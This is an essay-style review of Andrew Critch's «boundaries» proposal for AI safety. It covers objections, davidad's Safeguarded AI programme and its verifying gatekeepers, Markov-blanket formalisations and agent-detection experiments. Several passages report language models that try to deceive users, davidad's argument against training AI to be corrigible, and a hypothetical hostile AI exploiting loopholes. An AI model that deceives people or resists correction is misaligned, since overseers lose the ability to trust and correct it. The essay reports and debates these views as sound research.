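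Another objection is that someone who knows a man called Steve well could create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without telling him. Nothing reaches Steve, so his boundary is intact. One could reply that the new minds have boundaries too, and that hurting them violates those. This would forbid the act if the specification covers such minds, but it would not explain how the act wrongs Steve. The commenter who raised the objection was mainly worried about a very clever AI that already wanted to hurt Steve, and argued that fixing every loophole humans can find would not stop it from finding others.

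Infants and the dying raise a different problem. A commenter on Part 3a asked how boundaries form as a baby grows, and how they fade as a person loses agency over several years. Others asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates one. Infiltration is a matter of degree, so the mathematics can describe a partial boundary. But if protection depends on how well the boundary works, the people least able to defend themselves get the least protection. To avoid this, one has to decide on other grounds who deserves protection and then draw the boundary around them.

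Some boundaries seem to deserve no respect. The critic's example is killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would call ethical. Lakin considered a rule that minimises the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism and partly conceded the objection. For AI safety, a better reply is that a rule for machines can be stricter than a morality for people. It may be wise to forbid an AI from killing even when a human would be right to do it. But the AI would then also have to hold back when force is the only way to save someone. A system told to defend boundaries can't consistently do that, so it would need some way of weighing one violation against another.

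### What became of the plan

Critch, davidad, Garrabrant and ten others met for a Conceptual Boundaries Workshop on 10–12 February 2024. A newsletter with the same title as Lakin's dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, also records a $40,000 grant from the writer Scott Alexander for boundaries projects and workshops. davidad had hoped that Critch would write some indications of how to formalise boundary protocols. Many category theorists took part in a five-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop that April, but davidad could not attend.

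By then davidad was directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it produces. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that he had cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities.

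In 2026 davidad handed the programme to Nora Ammann and became its technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let AI agents prove software and other systems correct, starting with cybersecurity. One specification the thesis mentions is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. That comparison is hard to apply to the AI that stops maintaining the economy, since stopping may count as doing nothing. The thesis also calls for the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable, whereas boundaries had appealed to davidad and Critch partly because they seemed to avoid having to collect preferences.

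davidad himself has changed his mind about more than the programme. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he thinks that the Open Agency Architecture's premise, a world that coordinates to make everyone use AI safely, is gone. He has nevertheless lowered his estimate of the probability of doom from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. He expects many well-behaved AI systems to form a defensive coalition and use formal proofs to establish trust among themselves. He also opposes training AI to be corrigible, because this teaches it that it has no say in what happens to it. Critch's account of corrigibility asks the AI to open its boundary, and davidad now wants more protection for the AI's side of it.

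davidad is optimistic because he believes that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, a view he defended in January 2026 in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* If he is right, a minimal specification matters less, because its purpose was to make AI safe without relying on its morals. His opponent, Gabriel Alfour, replied that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and regularly try to deceive him. davidad agreed that they often try to deceive their users. His evidence that they understand goodness comes largely from long conversations with them, and he admits that he can't pass it on to others, so it is a poor reason for anyone else to give up on a specification. None of this shows a new flaw in boundaries.

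*Andrew Critch*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Critch as a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and chief executive of Encultured AI, which trades as HealthcareAgents. In February 2026 he published a long essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. Its title refers to Schelling points, the basis of his earlier conjecture that unrelated parties would come to respect one another's boundaries.

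## Does the definition pick out the right boundaries, and can they be found in data?

Infiltration and exfiltration measure how much a boundary leaks once someone has decided where it runs. To find a boundary with them, you would have to try many ways of dividing the world and keep those that leak least. Critics have doubted that this search would find the things Critch had in mind.

### An animal that may jump either way

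In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot mark out an agent. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If it is wide enough for both hops, it encloses a lot of empty air. If it encloses only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the first hop. A blanket works for an animal that sits still or moves predictably, but almost anything worth calling an agent reacts to its surroundings.

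Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. Once you know the value of every variable, no further information can change their probabilities, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow, because the variables can be quantities that follow the animal, such as the temperature of its skin or the light falling on it. He saw a difficulty with his own reply, since you apparently need to know where the agent is before you can choose such variables. Demski disagreed, arguing that you can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

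Another commenter observed that Critch's definition already allows for this. Critch defines V, A, P and E as functions of the complete state of the world, so the atoms that count as viscera can change from one state to the next. You could put the grasshopper's position in E and the push of its legs in A. A hop is then an influence of A on E, which Critch permits, and it causes no leak.

Demski withdrew the argument, saying he had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He still worried about Critch's wish to treat P as the system's input and A as its output, because input and output are causal ideas. "Heat this region" is a definite action, but "warm the grasshopper's skin" is not definite until you have found the grasshopper, and a sunlamp and a warm hand would have different side effects. One commenter suggested building a high-level causal model on top of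 the physical one and requiring that interventions on the two always agree. This looks like the right kind of answer, but the discussion ended before anyone worked it out for Critch's boundaries.

### Which histories count

A researcher who writes as Dalcy proposed testing Critch's definition on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. In some of them, such as Lenia, lifelike patterns glide across the grid. One neural network would learn to split such a world into V, A, P and E with as little leakage as possible, and another would then learn the decision rule. Dalcy planned to check whether leakage was lower in a world with a sturdy glider than in a world of random debris, but dropped the plan in August 2024.

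Both formulas average over possible histories, so someone has to choose how probable each history is. If a lone glider drifts through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world will leak very little, because so little happens. If the world also contains bullets and other patterns, most of these arbitrary boundaries should fail, while a glider that survives keeps its boundary. Dalcy thought the richer world gave the right answer but saw no objective way to decide which mishaps to include.

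In the clerk's room, infiltration depends on how much the street varies as well as on the wall. At q = 1, everything on the desk comes through the wall, and infiltration equals H(p), where p is the chance that the street's bit is 1. Infiltration is 1 bit if p is 0.5, 0.47 bits if p is 0.1, and 0.08 bits if p is 0.01. If the street never varies, infiltration is zero, even though q is still 1.

Critch could reply that the real world has only one true distribution over histories, and that very little information comes in from a quiet street. That correctly describes what crosses the wall, but it is a poor guide to what a hostile neighbour could send through it, and a safety rule has to cover events that have never happened.

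Dalcy's remedy was to start from the stable mechanisms in a world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food, and to test boundaries by intervening. In the clerk's room, you would set the street to 0 and then to 1, keep everything else the same, and see whether the desk changes, as it always does when q = 1. You would still have to decide which interventions are fair, since a bulldozer gets through any wall. But if even one fair intervention changes the desk, the boundary has a hole, which years of observation could miss if the street stayed quiet.

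Dalcy modelled this on the DeepMind definition of an agent, which *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a mouse. The mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Going right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this, it will start going left. An algorithm can work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them by recording which changes to the world alter which decision rules.

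This test deals well with the objection that a rock also has a boundary. A rock may happen to fit a pipe and block it, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Measuring leakage can't distinguish a rock from an animal, because a rock's boundary may leak as little as an animal's. Another suggestion, requiring a minimum exchange of information with the surroundings, would exclude the rock but include a mirror.

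The test also gives some odd results. A thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent unless its designers count as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of an AI system trained by trial and error, because its behaviour stops adapting when training ends. The test might also exclude some of Critch's own examples, such as the divided country that has a border but hardly behaves like an agent. The test can't find V, A, P and E in raw data, because the experimenter must already have a list of variables and a way to change each one.

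In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) compared intervention with passive observation as ways to identify which readings a simulated robot's actions could affect. They mixed the robot's true readings, such as joint angles, with irrelevant ones. Their method runs the robot 80 times with actions that rise and fall in waves and respond weakly to its state, and 80 times with random actions. It then keeps the readings that behave differently in the two sets of runs. The passive methods look for statistical links in recorded runs. In one experiment, a hidden process influenced both the robot's actions and 12 irrelevant readings. The scores below are averages over three robot tasks, and a perfect selection scores 1.

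| Method | Without the hidden influence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.498 | 0.455 |

With the hidden influence, mutual information wrongly admitted 8.5 of the 12 irrelevant readings on average. The conditional method estimates whether actions help to predict what comes next when you know the present state, so it is the closest of the three to Critch's formulas. It did badly in both conditions. These results are good evidence against relying on passive data when you can't observe everything, but they don't refute the definition, because Critch's E includes the whole environment. The hidden process would therefore belong to E, and its influence on the robot's actions would count as infiltration.

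Liu and colleagues also answer a narrower question than Critch's. They start from known actions and find what those actions affect. Their method detected effects even in readings where the robot's actions caused only about 5% of the variation. But it doesn't show where the robot's boundary is, because the things affected could include a ball on the other side of the room.

### Too many boundaries

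Low leakage isn't enough to pick out a boundary, because some useless boundaries leak nothing. If you put the whole world into P and leave V, A and E empty, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, and a decision rule fits perfectly because there is nothing for it to describe.

Rosas and colleagues instead take a world already divided into two parts and work out the boundary between them, which they call a causal blanket. To find what the first part sends out, they group all of its possible pasts that lead to the same predictions about the second part's next step. Doing the same in the other direction gives what the first part takes in. They prove that every pair of parts has exactly one such blanket, apart from relabelling.

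The proof is reassuring for anyone who already knows where to divide the world, but it also means that having a blanket doesn't set one division apart from another. Even the left and right halves of a room have one. Divisions differ in how well the blanket accounts for what the two parts do together. Rosas and colleagues measure this by the information that the two parts' next states share given both pasts, which is close to the third number missing from Critch's two formulas. But a good score doesn't identify an organism either, since two rocks on different continents would score very well.

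Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion by counting possible blankets. Every particle has a blanket at every moment, the number of possible blankets grows very rapidly with the number of particles, and letting blankets move adds many more. They conclude that choosing among them requires a further principle. They use simplicity, preferring the division that gives the most compact description of how the whole system behaves.

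Critch's further principle, property (d), is that the system makes decisions that keep it going. This is closer to what people mean by a living thing, but much harder to compute. Simplicity gives a program something definite to optimise, but it picks out flames and pendulums as readily as animals.

### Searches in simulated worlds

Beck and Ramstead built a program that labels each small element of a system as object, blanket or environment, and lets the labels change over time. They tried it on Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. In the program's most common solution, the swinging balls are the object and the still ones are the environment. A ball belongs to the blanket only around the moment of a collision, so the blanket is empty most of the time. In the next most common solution, the still balls are a blanket between an object on one side and an environment on the other.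 People see the toy in both ways, and its motion doesn't make either one correct.

On a burning fuse, the program labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the blanket, although the flame moves and is always burning new material. This is a practical answer to Eisenstat, since the blanket moves with the object. Some runs instead picked out the burnt fuse behind the flame, but these scored lower.

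The hardest test was a simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell, with a membrane and a nucleus. The program could identify up to eleven objects and found five: the initial disorder, the membrane, the membrane after it had grown whip-like arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Critch would call the membrane the cell's boundary, but the program treats it as a separate object. This is not a mistake, because Beck and Ramstead were looking for parts. It is more worrying for Critch's purposes that the membrane got a new label when it grew arms, because applying a rule that protects a living thing requires identifying it after it has changed shape. The program also doesn't divide the blanket into active and passive parts, so it doesn't test the directed half of Critch's definition.

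The agent-finding program of December 2025 comes closer to Critch's aims because it allows a chosen amount of leakage. Its data are unlabeled recordings of all the variables of several simple controllers, simulated in a shared environment. The program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by mutual information. It then tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks no more than the chosen amount. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

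The method had trouble with controllers that shared resources or otherwise interacted, and quickly merged them into one. The author thought this made sense because such controllers are not causally independent. But a Markov blanket only requires independence given the state of the boundary. Two clerks who communicate only through their trays have perfect boundaries by Critch's measures, however much they correspond. So the merging seems to be a fault of the method, which groups variables that move together and makes the groups larger when it fails. The fault is serious because boundaries matter most between parties that interact.

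The program also treated controllers that behaved identically as a single controller. The author's example is a set of solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way. Here the problem does lie in the data, because every panel's state is a copy of the others' and no passive measure can tell them apart. Shading one panel would show that it is separate from the rest.

The program needed many samples even for simple controllers, and it tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. The author redesigned the controllers to avoid rare changes, which makes the test easier than real life, where something people seldom use, such as a fire exit, is still part of how they deal with the world.

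### In the world or in the model?

Most of this work grew out of Friston's free energy principle. Friston divides a system much as Critch does, into internal, external, sensory and active states. The principle is that a system with a Markov blanket behaves as if minimising its free energy, a statistical quantity that sets an upper limit on how surprising its sensory states are. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch says his picture is very similar to Friston's and notes that a 2022 textbook co-written by Friston contains an almost identical diagram. He built his account separately, on Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, because he found Friston's writing on what counts as a decision or an action hard to follow.

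Critch thinks it is a crucial mistake to assume that organisms minimise free energy. Many settle for what is good enough. They can also bargain with one another to save energy for other goals, and they probably exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise. The point about bargaining seems to treat free energy as a kind of fuel, which it isn't. The point about why organisms exist is more important, because property (d) comes from it.

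Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, accuse writers on the free energy principle of confusing a model with the thing it models. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a scientist's model. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Pearl blanket". A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. Anyone who claims to have found a Friston blanket has to add premises about how the model relates to reality, and the claim then depends mostly on those premises.

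This objection applies less to Critch than to Friston's followers, because Critch's definition divides the world itself rather than a model of it. But it applies again when anyone tries to measure a boundary. Nobody has the full state of the world, so an observer has to choose variables, a time step and a range of histories, and the clerk's infiltration can go from zero to one bit depending on those choices.

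Some recent work accepts this dependence. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, treats a blanket's strength as a matter of degree that depends on the observer and the scale of observation. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, goes further by adding a designer's requirements to Beck and Ramstead's method. A cup's blanket is its wall, rim and handle. When the data are weak, the requirements largely determine what kind of boundary the program finds, and when the data carry no information, the requirements alone determine it. This is useful for design, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty because each side could bring its own requirements.

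For bargaining, Critch only needs parties who want different things to be able to measure the same boundary and get the same answer, even if the boundary isn't independent of every observer. They could do that if they first agreed on the variables and the range of histories. Most reasonable choices of these will probably give nearly the same result for a cell membrane, but they may not for a family's privacy or a company's trade secrets. If they don't, the parties would have to bargain over the model before using it to settle anything else.
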